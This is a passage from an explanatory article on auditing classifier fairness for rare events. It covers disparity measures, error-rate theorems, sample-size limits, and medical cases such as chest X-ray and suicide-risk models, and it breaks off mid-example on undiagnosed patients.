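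They then imagine a treatment that cuts the rates to 2.2 deaths per 100,000 for Black men and 1.0 for white men. The ratio would be 2.2, slightly above its 1990 level, although the disease would have almost disappeared in both groups. Few people would call that worse than 1990. This is probably the clearest case against relying on the ratio alone, and it also applies to a classifier whose developers have cut false alarms to almost nothing for everyone.

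The ratio can also improve while the difference widens and both groups do worse. Obesity among American men with little education rose from 13.8% in the late 1970s to 24.1% around 1990, and among men with more education from 8.6% to 17.1%. The ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41, but the difference grew from 5.2 to 7.0 percentage points.

Harper and colleagues argue that someone who uses the ratio alone implicitly takes a strict egalitarian position, in which equality matters regardless of how well or badly everyone is doing. Using the difference leaves room for other concerns, such as whether both groups benefited. They ask researchers not to rely on a single measure and to explain the value judgment behind their choice, but they don't recommend one measure over the other.

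Asada, in *On the choice of absolute or relative inequality measures*, disputes the philosophical part, arguing that the choice of measure doesn't depend on whether equality matters in itself, and that the absolute level of health influences both kinds of measure in almost all real comparisons of several populations. The second point fits the bell-curve table, where both the gap and the ratio change with the threshold.

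According to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, reviews typically recommend reporting both absolute and relative measures, in line with the STROBE guidelines for observational studies. Many health studies still report only relative measures, while machine learning studies tend to report only absolute ones.

### When the groups really differ in risk

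A large ratio can also mislead about its cause. Suppose a model sorts people into two levels of risk and flags everyone at the higher level. In both groups, 20% of people at the higher level have the disease, as do 0.05% of those at the lower level. The model is therefore calibrated across the groups, meaning that a given score implies the same risk for anyone. The groups differ only in how many people are at the higher level. The counts are per 100,000 people, rounded.

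| | Higher-prevalence group | Lower-prevalence group |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| People flagged | 750 | 250 |
| Cases found | 150 | 50 |
| False alarms | 600 | 200 |
| Cases missed | 50 | 50 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 50% |

Healthy people in the first group get three times as many false alarms, and ill people in the second group are twice as likely to go undetected. Yet the model treats people with the same risk the same way. Both disparities come from how risk is distributed in the two groups.

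Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proves that this is a general pattern. The model must be calibrated across the groups, with higher scores meaning higher risk, and the groups' scores must have the monotone likelihood ratio described above. If prevalence differs, then at any threshold that flags some people and not others, the group with the higher prevalence has a higher false positive rate, a lower false negative rate, and a positive predictive value at least as high as the other group's.

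Camp also gives minimum sizes for these disparities. Let group 1 have the higher prevalence, $p_1$, and group 2 the lower, $p_2$. At least one of these two inequalities must hold:

$$\frac{\text{FNR}_2}{\text{FNR}_1} \ge \frac{p_1}{p_2}, \qquad \frac{\text{FPR}_1}{\text{FPR}_2} \ge \frac{1-p_2}{1-p_1}.$$

These inequalities hold because the two groups' score curves cross once. Each score below the crossing point is proportionally more common in group 2, and each score above it is proportionally more common in group 1. If the threshold is at or below the crossing point, everyone the model passes over has a score that is more common in group 2. Because a score means the same risk in both groups, group 2 has at least as many missed cases per person as group 1. It also has fewer total cases per person, so dividing missed cases by total cases gives the first inequality. If the threshold is at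 or above the crossing point, the same reasoning about false alarms gives the second.

At the prevalences in the COMPAS data, the minimum ratios are about 1.3 for false negatives and 1.2 for false positives. Camp finds that the scores roughly meet both conditions. The usual threshold is close to the crossing point, so both inequalities should hold there. The actual false positive rate for black defendants was almost twice that for white defendants, well above the minimum ratio.

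For a rare event, the second inequality guarantees only that the ratio of false positive rates is slightly above 1. The minimum ratio is 0.999/0.998, or about 1.001, for prevalences of 0.2% and 0.1%, and still only 1.01 for prevalences of 1% and 0.01%. The first inequality would guarantee a ratio of false negative rates of at least 2 for prevalences of 0.2% and 0.1%, but it need not hold at the high thresholds that rare events usually require. When a model misses nearly every case in both groups, both false negative rates are close to 1, and so is their ratio.

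These are only minimums. In the example above, the ratio of false positive rates is 3, although the theorem requires a ratio of only 1.001. So for rare events the theorem predicts which group will have more false alarms but is of little use for estimating how many more. An auditor can't use it to decide that a ratio of 3 is normal and a ratio of 5 is suspicious. Camp warns against using the results to set expected ranges, or as an excuse not to check a model for harm.

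The direction of the difference can still be informative. Sweden's model for selecting parents to investigate had both a higher false positive rate and a higher sensitivity for people with a foreign background. The theorem predicts this combination for a group with more mistakes, but the combination doesn't prove that more mistakes were the cause. Groups A and B in the screening example have the same prevalence, so their error rates would have to match under the theorem's conditions. The fivefold ratio between them means that at least one condition fails. Either a score means different things in the two groups, or the scores are distributed less regularly than the theorem assumes.

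Error rates also depend on people who are nowhere near the threshold, a problem economists call infra-marginality. Suppose a clinic starts testing another 100,000 healthy people from group B, all at such low risk that the model flags none of them. Group B's false positive rate drops from 0.5% to 0.25%, and the ratio to group A's rate drops from 5 to 2.5, even though the same 500 people get false alarms. Camp describes a harsher version, in which police arrest many more low-risk Black residents for minor offences. The added arrests would lower the false positive rate for Black defendants and make the risk score look fairer to them.

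Forcing the rates to match can therefore hurt the group that most needs help. If a developer equalised sensitivity in the two-level example by withdrawing 250 flags from the higher-prevalence group, about 50 more ill people in that group would go undetected. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure.

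Calibration and equal error rates are sometimes compatible, however. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Vijaykumar (2020) shows when calibrated scores can give equal error rates at any threshold shared by both groups, and gives an algorithm to search for the most accurate such scores. On COMPAS, the method removed the error-rate disparities while keeping the scores calibrated. By Camp's theorem, such scores cannot also have a monotone likelihood ratio when prevalence differs, so the distribution of scores has to change.

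That result also shows why "the groups differ in risk" is an incomplete defence of a model. The theorem's distributions are of the model's scores, which depend on the data available to it. If the model has poor data on one group, it may give most of that group's members a score near the group's average. Those scores can be calibrated even though better data would have distinguished the ill from the healthy. A disparity reflects the groups' risks alone only if the model is about equally informative for both groups.

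## What can be measured when a group has only a few true cases?

The worked examples so far have used known error rates. In practice, an auditor estimates them from a sample, and when the label is rare, the sample has few true cases for estimating sensitivity. A measured gap near zero may then mean that the model works equally well in both groups, or only that the sample is too small to reveal a difference.

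### Ten cases in each group

Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and an auditor tests a model on 10,000 people from each of two groups. If each group contains ten ill people, measured sensitivity can change only in steps of 10 percentage points. The table shows what the auditor can expect if the model's true sensitivity is 80% in both groups, and if it is 90% in one and 80% in the other.

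| | True sensitivities 80% and 80% | True sensitivities 90% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average measured gap | 13.9 points | 14.6 points |
| Chance of a measured gap of exactly zero | 22% | 21% |
| Chance of a measured gap of 20 points or more | 39% | 42% |

The two columns are almost the same. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 14 points, and a real gap of 10 points raises that average by less than one point. A measured gap of zero is about equally likely with or without a real gap of 10 points, so it is almost no evidence that the sensitivities match. When the real gap is 10 points, the group with the lower true sensitivity also has a 16% chance of having the higher measured sensitivity.

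The gap in false positive rate is much easier to measure, because each group has 9,990 healthy people. If the true rates are 0.1% and 0.5%, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of the chance error) is less than 0.1 points. For the sensitivity gap, it is about 18 points. The equalized odds difference for a rare label is nearly always the sensitivity gap, which is the less reliable of the two measurements.

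### How many cases are enough?

The power of a statistical test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. To distinguish sensitivities $s_1$ and $s_2$ on those terms, an auditor needs roughly this many true cases in each group:

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_2(1-s_2)}{(s_1 - s_2)^2}.$$

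The constant is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, using the bell-curve cutoffs for the 5% risk and the 80% power. Telling a rate of 90% from a rate of 80% takes 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 cases per group. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, finding that many cases takes about 200,000 people per group. If one group makes up a tenth of the population, a random sample would need about two million people.

The next table shows the average gap that chance produces when both groups have a true sensitivity of 80%. It also shows the smallest real gap that an auditor would detect 80% of the time if the better-served group's sensitivity were 90%.

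| Cases per group | People per group at 0.1% prevalence | Average gap from chance | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 14 points | about 50 points |
| 50 | 50,000 | 6 points | 22 points |
| 200 | 200,000 | 3 points | 10 points |
| 800 | 800,000 | 1.6 points | 5 points |

The usual tolerances are hard to test with so few cases. With a tolerance of 0.01, for example, detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 89% would take almost 15,000 cases per group, or about 15 million people per group at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

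Extra cases from a large group don't make up for a shortage in a small one. If a model's sensitivity is 90% for the majority and 80% for the minority, an auditor would need about 125 true cases from the minority to detect the difference, even with unlimited cases from the majority.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, therefore treat the number of true cases in the smallest group as the effective sample size of an equalized odds audit. They simulated 16 disease-prediction tasks with 12,000 patients each and compared groups defined by 15 characteristics, including race, income and housing. For each characteristic, they calculated the smallest detectable gap and counted the diseases in which the actual gap was statistically significant. Five of the 15 show the pattern:

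| Characteristic | Equalized odds difference | Cases in smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 0.10 | 112 | 0.17 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

Gap size was a fairly weak guide to significance, with a rank correlation of 0.56 across the 15 characteristics. Dividing each gap by its smallest detectable gap raised the correlation to 0.78. Roy and colleagues stress that the result for age doesn't show that the model treats age groups alike, because the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect was about three times as large as the one it found.

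The smallest detectable gap is a rough guide. The disability gap was statistically significant for every disease despite being well below the supposed minimum, perhaps partly because the significance tests pooled three simulated cohorts. Although the simulated diseases were common, with prevalences of 17% to 38%, the smallest group had only about three cases when Roy and colleagues divided patients by both race and insurance. The smallest detectable gap was then 1.02, larger than any gap can be. The same problem would arise in a group of 3,000 people for a disease with a prevalence of 0.1%, because the group would have about three cases.

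### When nobody in the sample gets a false alarm

A small group may also have too few healthy people to measure a very low false positive rate. Suppose a model flags none of 600 healthy people in one group and 10 of 20,000 in another. The measured rates are 0% and 0.05%, a gap of 0.05 percentage points that seems to favour the first group.

If the first group's true rate of false positives is $r$, the chance of seeing none among 600 people is $(1-r)^{600}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 3/600, or 0.5%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The first group's true rate could plausibly be ten times the second group's, or far below it. But even a rate of 0.5% would make the gap only 0.45 percentage points, so an auditor could be confident that the gap is below 1 point while knowing almost nothing about the ratio of the two rates.

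Doctors call this calculation the rule of three. After zero events in $n$ people, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and gives it for samples of more than 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation, including for separate age and gender groups. By this rule, showing that the first group's rate is no higher than 0.05% would take 6,000 healthy people with no false alarms.

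When a disease is very rare, one false positive in a trial can drastically change a test's estimated positive predictive value. *The First Positive* considers a test that finds every case of a disease affecting one person in 250,000. Its positive predictive value is 100% if its false positive rate is zero, but only 4.9% if that rate is one in 13,000. A trial with 13,000 healthy participants could easily produce either rate by chance.

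The rate ratio is also undefined when the rate in its denominator is zero. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists the usual remedies, including reporting only the absolute difference and applying a continuity correction. Reporting only the difference drops the ratio just when a small absolute gap is least informative. A common continuity correction adds 0.5 to each count. In the example, this gives the first group a rate of 0.5/601, or 0.08%, and the second a rate of 10.5/20,001, or 0.05%. The group without any false alarms now has the higher rate, only because its sample was smaller.

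### Exact zeros and missing values

Sensitivity is undefined in a group with no true cases. If the prevalence is 0.1% in each of two groups, and 1,000 people are randomly sampled from each, there is a 60% chance that at least one sample contains no true cases.

Brzezinski and colleagues listed all 553 million possible outcomes for 56 people and examined gaps in six measures: accuracy, the share flagged, sensitivity, the false positive rate, positive predictive value and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged people who truly lack the event). When 28 of the 56 people are true cases, the sensitivity gap is exactly zero in about 2% of the outcomes and undefined in about 1%. With only two true cases, those shares rise to 20% and 60%.

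One can check the last two figures by hand. There are ten ways to distribute two cases between two groups and between "found" and "missed". Six put both cases in the same group, so sensitivity is undefined for the other group. Of the remaining four, two give a gap of zero.

The gaps in accuracy and in the share of people flagged are undefined only when a group is empty, which is partly why Brzezinski and colleagues recommend them for unbalanced data. But when a disease is rare, neither gap depends much on how people who have it are classified.

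They warn about the small total and also acknowledge that treating every outcome as equally likely is a strong assumption, since few people would use a classifier that gets most cases wrong. They kept the assumption because it requires no choice of dataset or model, and because even a good classifier can fail for a while when its data change. The assumption can also understate how often the gap is zero. With one case in each group and a true sensitivity of 90% in both, the gap is zero 82% of the time, compared with 50% when every outcome is equally likely.

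Their census experiment compared women with men across 50 random splits of the data. The sensitivity gap became unstable when high earners were rarest, but the models also became much worse. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, found 83% of high earners when they made up half of the sample and only 3% when they made up 1%. For logistic regression, the share found fell from 74% to 4%. Models this weak often find no high earners in either group, which makes the gap zero. At the 1% share, each model had only about seven high earners to learn from. The experiment therefore mixes the difficulty of measuring a gap with the difficulty of training a model, and one dataset can't show which matters more in others.

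### Why noise makes gaps larger on average

Although a small sample often gives a gap of exactly zero, on average it exaggerates the gap. Chance errors average out in a signed difference, but taking the absolute value makes the negative differences positive, so they no longer cancel the others. This is why two equal sensitivities produced an average gap of 14 points.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the same thing happens when auditors summarise differences across many groups. It examines six summaries, including the difference between the best and worst groups, their ratio, and the variance. In simulations that divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, all six were too high on average, and the error grew as the groups became smaller. An attribute with many small groups, such as language, can therefore appear to have larger disparities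 than one with fewer groups, such as age, even when the true variation is the same.

For the variance, the size of the error has a simple formula:

$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}.$$

Suppose every group has ten true cases and a true sensitivity of 80%. The true variance between groups is zero, but the squared standard error in each group is 0.8 × 0.2 / 10, or 0.016. An auditor would typically find that the measured sensitivities have a standard deviation of almost 13 points.

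Lum and colleagues correct the variance estimate by subtracting the average squared standard error. They found that the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the original one, adds a second round of chance error. In simulations with 100 groups that truly performed alike, none of the 1,000 intervals for the uncorrected estimate contained the true variance of zero, although about 95% should have. The intervals for the corrected estimate also all missed zero. Subtracting both rounds of error, which they call a double correction, gave intervals that contained the true value at least 93% of the time in all four scenarios they tried.

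The correction changed the conclusion for a real model that predicted high income from census data. The smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test data and the smallest age group 0.1%, or about 15 people. The ordinary intervals indicated real variation in sensitivity by both race and age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so Lum and colleagues could neither rule out equal sensitivity nor confirm it.

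### Training a model on gaps that may be noise

A developer who penalises every measured gap during training may make the model worse to remove differences that exist only in the sample. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a penalty, SAFER, that mostly excludes differences chance could explain. SAFER is designed for groups defined by several attributes at once, such as young foreign-born women. These groups often have few true cases because they are small, even when the label is common.

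The method builds on the significant excess, which is the distance between zero and the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. If the measured gap is 15 points and the interval runs from 4 to 26, the excess is 4 points. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero. During training, SAFER uses a related statistical test to set a threshold for each group and mainly penalises the part of the gap above it. It also applies a small penalty to gaps of any size.

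The paper compares SAFER with six other methods on five datasets covering income, reoffending, credit and health insurance. Among settings that at least halved the average significant excess in sensitivity, SAFER had the lowest prediction error on every dataset. It had a clear advantage on the income data, where its error score was 0.383 and the next best method's was 0.411. The difference was negligible on the German credit data, at 0.535 against 0.536. The comparison somewhat favours SAFER because it measures fairness by the quantity SAFER aims to reduce.

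The German data show the value of the threshold more directly. The training set had 500 people and 32 overlapping groups, with about 11 positive cases per group. Almost none of the gaps in the test data were significant. Without the threshold, a strong penalty raised the error score from 0.53 to 0.69, about what a model would get by predicting 50% for everyone. With the threshold, the error score stayed near 0.53.

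In a simulation with known gaps, an ordinary penalty reduced the average gap in the groups with the fewest cases by 9.0 points in the training data but only 3.7 points in new data, because it had mostly fitted noise. SAFER reduced the gap by 9.8 points in the training data and 7.1 in new data, with a similar prediction error. SAFER also left smaller significant gaps in the groups with the most cases, but the paper calls that evidence only directional because the differences between methods weren't statistically significant.

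The same caution can leave a real disparity uncorrected. When the researchers built in a true sensitivity gap of 15 points, their test detected it in 9% of groups with about 5 positive cases, 52% of those with 30 and 95% of those with 120. At a disease prevalence of 0.1%, a group of 5,000 people would have about five cases, so SAFER would usually do little about a gap of that size. The paper recommends treating such a group as unresolved. A developer can collect more data or combine similar groups, and can look for other evidence of harm in the features the model uses and in how people apply its decisions.

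## What do studies of rare diseases and rare clinical events show?

Medical studies of rare events often find large differences in sensitivity between groups, sometimes for models that look fair by another measure. One model of suicide risk flagged 62% of the visits that preceded a suicide among White patients, but only 10% among Black patients. Many of the largest gaps are based on a few dozen cases or fewer, so they are better evidence that a problem exists than of how large it is.

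### Underdiagnosis on chest X-rays

An early study of missed diagnoses by group looked at whether a chest X-ray shows any disease, which isn't rare in a hospital. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections with 707,626 images in total. The models predicted a "no finding" label, so a false positive in the paper is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy, which would usually be called a false negative.

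Only one of the collections, MIMIC-CXR, recorded race and insurance. In that collection, the models more often missed disease in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The models also less often labelled healthy people in these groups as sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpreted this as selective underdiagnosis, because a model that was worse for a group would make both kinds of error more often. But the same pattern appears whenever one group's scores are lower overall and the same threshold is applied to everyone.

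Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, describe how later researchers followed up that possibility. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that underdiagnosis is hard to study because the groups differ in disease prevalence and label quality. Glocker and colleagues found that a model ranked patients about equally well within each racial group but had different error rates at the shared threshold. When they resampled the test patients to account for age and prevalence, some of those differences shrank.

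Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models covering 13 findings. They measured ranking by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. No model's AUC differed by a statistically significant amount between racial groups at either of the two hospitals that recorded race. The false positive rate did differ significantly by race, in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps between the groups with the highest and lowest rates were 12 and 6 percentage points, respectively.

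Those gaps are far from zero because the researchers set each threshold to catch 80% of the true cases in a validation sample, however many false alarms that caused. Despite the AUC result, the models may still rank some groups' patients less well, because at the hospital with the larger gaps, an AUC difference below about 0.08 would typically not have counted as significant.

### Rare findings and the choice of threshold

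If groups differ mainly at the threshold, moving the threshold should change which patients a model misses. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, using rare findings in MIMIC-CXR and a smaller collection, VinDr-CXR. They defined rarity separately in each collection, by how often a finding appeared in the training images.

| | VinDr | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
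| Test images | 1,500 | 78,946 |
| Rare findings | 5 of 15 | 13 of 40 |
| True cases per rare finding | 3 to 19 | 48 to 454 |
| Prevalence of each rare finding | 0.2% to 1.3% | 0.06% to 0.6% |
| Groups compared | Sex, age | Sex, age, race, insurance |

They built six variants of a model on the same type of neural network. Five differ in training. The sixth keeps the fifth variant's scores and changes only the thresholds for rare findings. These are the shares of true cases that each variant missed on MIMIC:

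| Variant | Method | Miss rate, all patients | Miss rate, worst-off racial group |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Standard training | 85.9% | 96.0% |
| M2 | Less weight on easy negative cases | 86.4% | 96.5% |
| M3 | M2 plus more weight on rare findings | 85.1% | 96.4% |
| M4 | Training that focuses on the group with the largest errors | 88.8% | 98.4% |
| M5 | M2 plus more weight on rare combinations of finding and group | 86.6% | 94.5% |
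| M6 | M5 with new thresholds for rare findings | 74.1% | 88.0% |

Changing the training had little effect on miss rates. M4, which uses a method designed to protect the worst-off group, had the highest miss rates in both columns. The first five variants use the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances positive predictive value and sensitivity. M6 instead uses the thresholds that find the most cases in the worst-off group while keeping at least 5% of flags correct in the validation data. Changing the thresholds alone cut the miss rate by 12.5 points for all patients and 6.5 points for the worst-off racial group.

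Whether M5 looks fair depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap in miss rate | 7.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Ratio of miss rates | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| Sensitivity, all patients | 13.4% | 25.9% |
| Sensitivity, worst-off racial group | 5.5% | 12.0% |
| Ratio of sensitivities | 2.4 | 2.2 |

M5 is 2.4 times as likely to detect a rare finding in patients overall as in the worst-off racial group, although the gap of 8 points and the miss-rate ratio of 1.09 both make the disparity look modest. The gap is small partly because M5 detects so few cases in any group. These figures compare the worst-off group with the average for all patients, so the difference between the worst-off and best-off groups is probably larger.

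M6 roughly doubles sensitivity for the worst-off group, but its absolute gap is nearly twice as wide. If an auditor treated the two rates as belonging to two groups and allowed a gap of up to 10 points, M5 would pass and M6 would fail. Preferring M5 on that basis would be unreasonable, because M6 misses fewer patients in both comparisons.

Comparing false positive rates would do little to reveal a disparity in either case. M5 flags rare findings 6.4 times per 100 images, spread over 13 findings, so the false positive rate per finding averages below 0.5%. In any large group, the average gap would be a fraction of a percentage point.

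### The price in alerts

The new thresholds tripled the number of flags on MIMIC, from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 images, or about 10,000 more flags over the whole test set. If the average change in miss rate applies to all 2,889 rare cases, the extra flags identify about 360 more of them, which is 28 extra flags per additional case.

When Pham and colleagues applied a stricter rule, requiring at least 10% of validation flags to be right, the model produced 7.1 flags per 100 images and missed 81.1% of cases. By the same estimate, it raised about 550 extra flags to find 160 extra cases, or three to four extra flags per extra case. Much of the first improvement therefore takes few extra flags, but the number needed for each further case rises steeply. Pham and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a policy decision for each clinic.

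On VinDr the improvement was larger, but so was the increase in flags. M5 missed 47.1% of rare cases with 4.9 flags per 100 images, while M6 missed 26.9% with 38.9 flags. The stricter version missed 31.3% with 18.2 flags.

These VinDr figures come from only 56 true cases. The published numbers are consistent with an average that weights the five rare findings equally, so one patient can change it a lot. Atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, has three cases in the test set, so detecting one more would lower the overall miss rate by almost 7 points. The 95% interval for M6's miss rate runs from 8% to 40%.

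The group results are even less certain. With M6, the miss rate is 15.7% for the worst-off sex and 13.3% for the worst-off age group, both lower than the 26.9% for everyone. This would normally be impossible, but only 49% of VinDr test images have usable information on sex and only 31% have an age, so the group figures omit many patients and may omit a whole finding. The improvement from the new thresholds still looks real, because it also appeared on MIMIC and when the researchers applied the same rule to the other variants' scores.

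### Suicide after a clinic visit

Suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit is rarer than any of these X-ray findings. *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2021) describes research by Yates Coley and colleagues on almost 14 million outpatient visits to seven American health systems. Suicide followed 3,143 visits, or about 2 in 10,000. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a random forest on half the patients and tested them on the rest.

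The next table shows the logistic regression's results when it flags the 10% of visits with the highest risk. The suicide rates cover both halves of the data, and the last column is the suicide rate times the miss rate.

| Patients | Suicides, per 10,000 visits | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Missed, per 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.65 | 62.2% (59.2% to 65.0%) | 1.0 |
| Race or ethnicity not recorded | 5.71 | 27.5% (21.0% to 34.7%) | 4.1 |
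| Black | 0.56 | 10.0% (0% to 23.0%) | 0.5 |

The gap in sensitivity between White and Black patients is 52 points. The random forest had a similar gap, with sensitivities of 52.8% for White patients and 6.7% for Black patients. At a higher threshold, which flagged only the top 5% of visits, one of the models still found nearly half of the suicides among White patients, but only about 7% among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Flagging a tenth of visits at random would find about 10% of suicides, so the logistic regression may have been close to useless for Black patients, unless it flagged far fewer than a tenth of their visits.

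An audit that counted missed suicides as a share of all visits would reach the opposite conclusion. That share would be half as high for Black patients as for White patients, because suicide was much less common after Black patients' visits. The two shares would differ by 0.005 percentage points.

The sensitivity for Black patients is very uncertain, though. Suicide followed 65 of their visits in the two halves combined, and the two models' percentages are consistent with flagging three and two of 30 such visits. One person can account for several visits, so if these patients had the study's average number of visits per death, the 30 visits came from seven or eight people. Even so, the upper end of the interval for Black patients is 23%, far below the result for White patients.

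Moving the threshold would not solve the whole problem here, because the logistic regression also ranked visits less well for patients with no recorded race or ethnicity (AUC 0.64) than for White patients (AUC 0.83). In the X-ray models, by contrast, racial differences appeared mainly at the threshold.

Coley's team studied models that predict suicide death, while clinics were using a model that predicts self-harm and suicide attempts. According to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, a similar audit of the model in use in Washington found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance. Attempts are more common than deaths, so a model that predicts them can be trained on more cases, which may explain part of the difference.

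### Attempts, pass marks and very small groups

Models of suicide attempts can still have wide gaps between groups at a high threshold. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) covers a study by Santiago Papini and colleagues of 1.4 million mental health visits in Northern California. About 6.5 per 1,000 visits were followed by an attempt within 90 days. The headline is favourable because the AUC was 0.85 overall and varied little between groups.

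At 95% specificity (a 5% false positive rate), sensitivity ranged from 28% for American Indian or Alaska Native patients to 48% for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. At 99% specificity, it ranged from 7% for patients of other or unreported race to 38% for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. The widest gap grew from 20 to 31 points as the false positive rate fell from 5% to 1%. Picking the highest and lowest of several groups exaggerates the gap somewhat, but the 95% intervals for the 7% and 38% figures are far apart. Papini and colleagues recommended that clinicians always consider other information about a patient's risk.

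Low sensitivity can also make a fixed limit on the gap between groups too easy to meet. Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning*, trained five types of suicide model on records from Maryland. They counted a model as fair if two groups' sensitivities differed by no more than 10 points, so a model that found 7% of suicides in one group and none in another would pass. In their data on people who had died, 4.1% of them by suicide, two of the models found only 6.4% and 6.7% of the suicides.

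Kitchen and colleagues' other datasets included living patients, so the share of suicides fell to 0.2%. In the hospital records, one regression model found 13% of suicides, so it too could have passed the test with sensitivities of 15% in one group and 6% in another. The test is more informative for their best model on those records, which found 50%. They report no bias by age, sex or race, although even that type of model had a 20-point gap between age groups in one of the datasets. The gaps between people with and without recorded psychiatric conditions were much larger, reaching 56 points for some models. The models were better at finding people the health system already knew to be at risk.

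Ratio tests also have problems with rare events. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) used 755,322 visits to UMass Memorial Health, of which 0.15% preceded a suicide attempt. Specificity was similar for Black and White patients, but sensitivity for Black patients was zero in some tests. The four-fifths rule requires one group's sensitivity to be at least 80% of another's, and most models failed it by race.

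However, the test data included only one Black patient with an attempt in primary care and twelve in mental health clinics. The model that Josselyn and colleagues chose for primary care found 44% of attempts overall, so it would fail the four-fifths rule whether its sensitivity for that one patient was 0% or 100%, and the failure doesn't show how the model treats Black patients in primary care.

Some groups are almost absent from the samples originally used to validate a model. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* evaluated existing models on 331,588 visits by 13,761 patients, 94% of them American Indian or Alaska Native. The earlier validation sample for one of those models reported no American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and in the sample for another they made up 1.1% of visits.

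Some models of rare events have similar error rates across groups. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks* found comparable false negative and false positive rates for Black and White patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who had received opioids. A version that predicted risk three months ahead caught 69% of cases, and 18% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply a prevalence of nearly 4%, which is high for this kind of event and makes the model easier to train and test.

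### Facial analysis for genetic syndromes

Many rare genetic disorders affect the shape of the face, and several tools suggest diagnoses from a photograph. GestaltMatcher compares a patient's face with those of people with known disorders and lists the closest matches. *GestaltMatcher Database* (Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues, 2024) collected 10,980 images of 8,346 patients with 581 disorders to study how ancestry affects such tools. About 67% of the patients had European ancestry, 19% Asian and 7% African.

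Accuracy here means how often the correct disorder was among the tool's first five suggestions, which is a kind of sensitivity. Adding non-European patients to the data raised this accuracy by 11.29% without lowering it for European patients. In this case, at least, better data helped the groups that had been worse off, which is the reverse of levelling down.

The evidence on DeepGestalt, another of these tools, is mixed. According to *Efficiency of Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping (DeepGestalt)*, the sensitivity of early versions varied with ethnic background for certain syndromes, but studies of later versions found no major effect. The paper's own tests found high sensitivity for both White and non-White patients, but included few images of non-White patients. *Population-specific facial traits and diagnosis accuracy of genetic and rare diseases*, a study in Colombia, concludes that ancestry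 affects the accuracy of current diagnostic tools.

False positives are harder to assess. *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)* used 4,796 images of patients with a syndrome but only 323 images of people without one. By the rule of three, even zero false positives among 323 people would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 0.9%. For a syndrome that affects one person in 10,000, that rate would mean about 90 false alarms per true case. The upper limit for any single ethnic group would be even higher.

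*AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a review, argues that facial tools still need prospective validation across diverse populations, which means testing them on new patients before anyone knows the diagnosis. Such tests matter because photograph collections contain only people already diagnosed. Lesmann and colleagues cite research in which European clinicians failed to recognise the facial signs of syndromes in people of African ancestry. Patients overlooked in this way never enter the collection, so no one can count the tool's failures on them.

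### When undiagnosed patients count as healthy

Most medical datasets record a disease only if somebody has diagnosed it. An undiagnosed patient therefore counts as healthy, both when the model trains and when an auditor tests it. If doctors diagnose one group less often, the auditor measures the model's sensitivity for that group only on the minority of cases that doctors have diagnosed.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100,000 people, 100 of whom have a rare disease. Doctors have diagnosed 90 of the 100 in group A and 40 in group B. In both groups, a model flags 90% of the diagnosed patients and 20% of the undiagnosed ones, who tend to have fewer test results and clinic visits on record.

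| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed patients | 90 | 40 |
| Diagnosed patients flagged | 81 | 36 |
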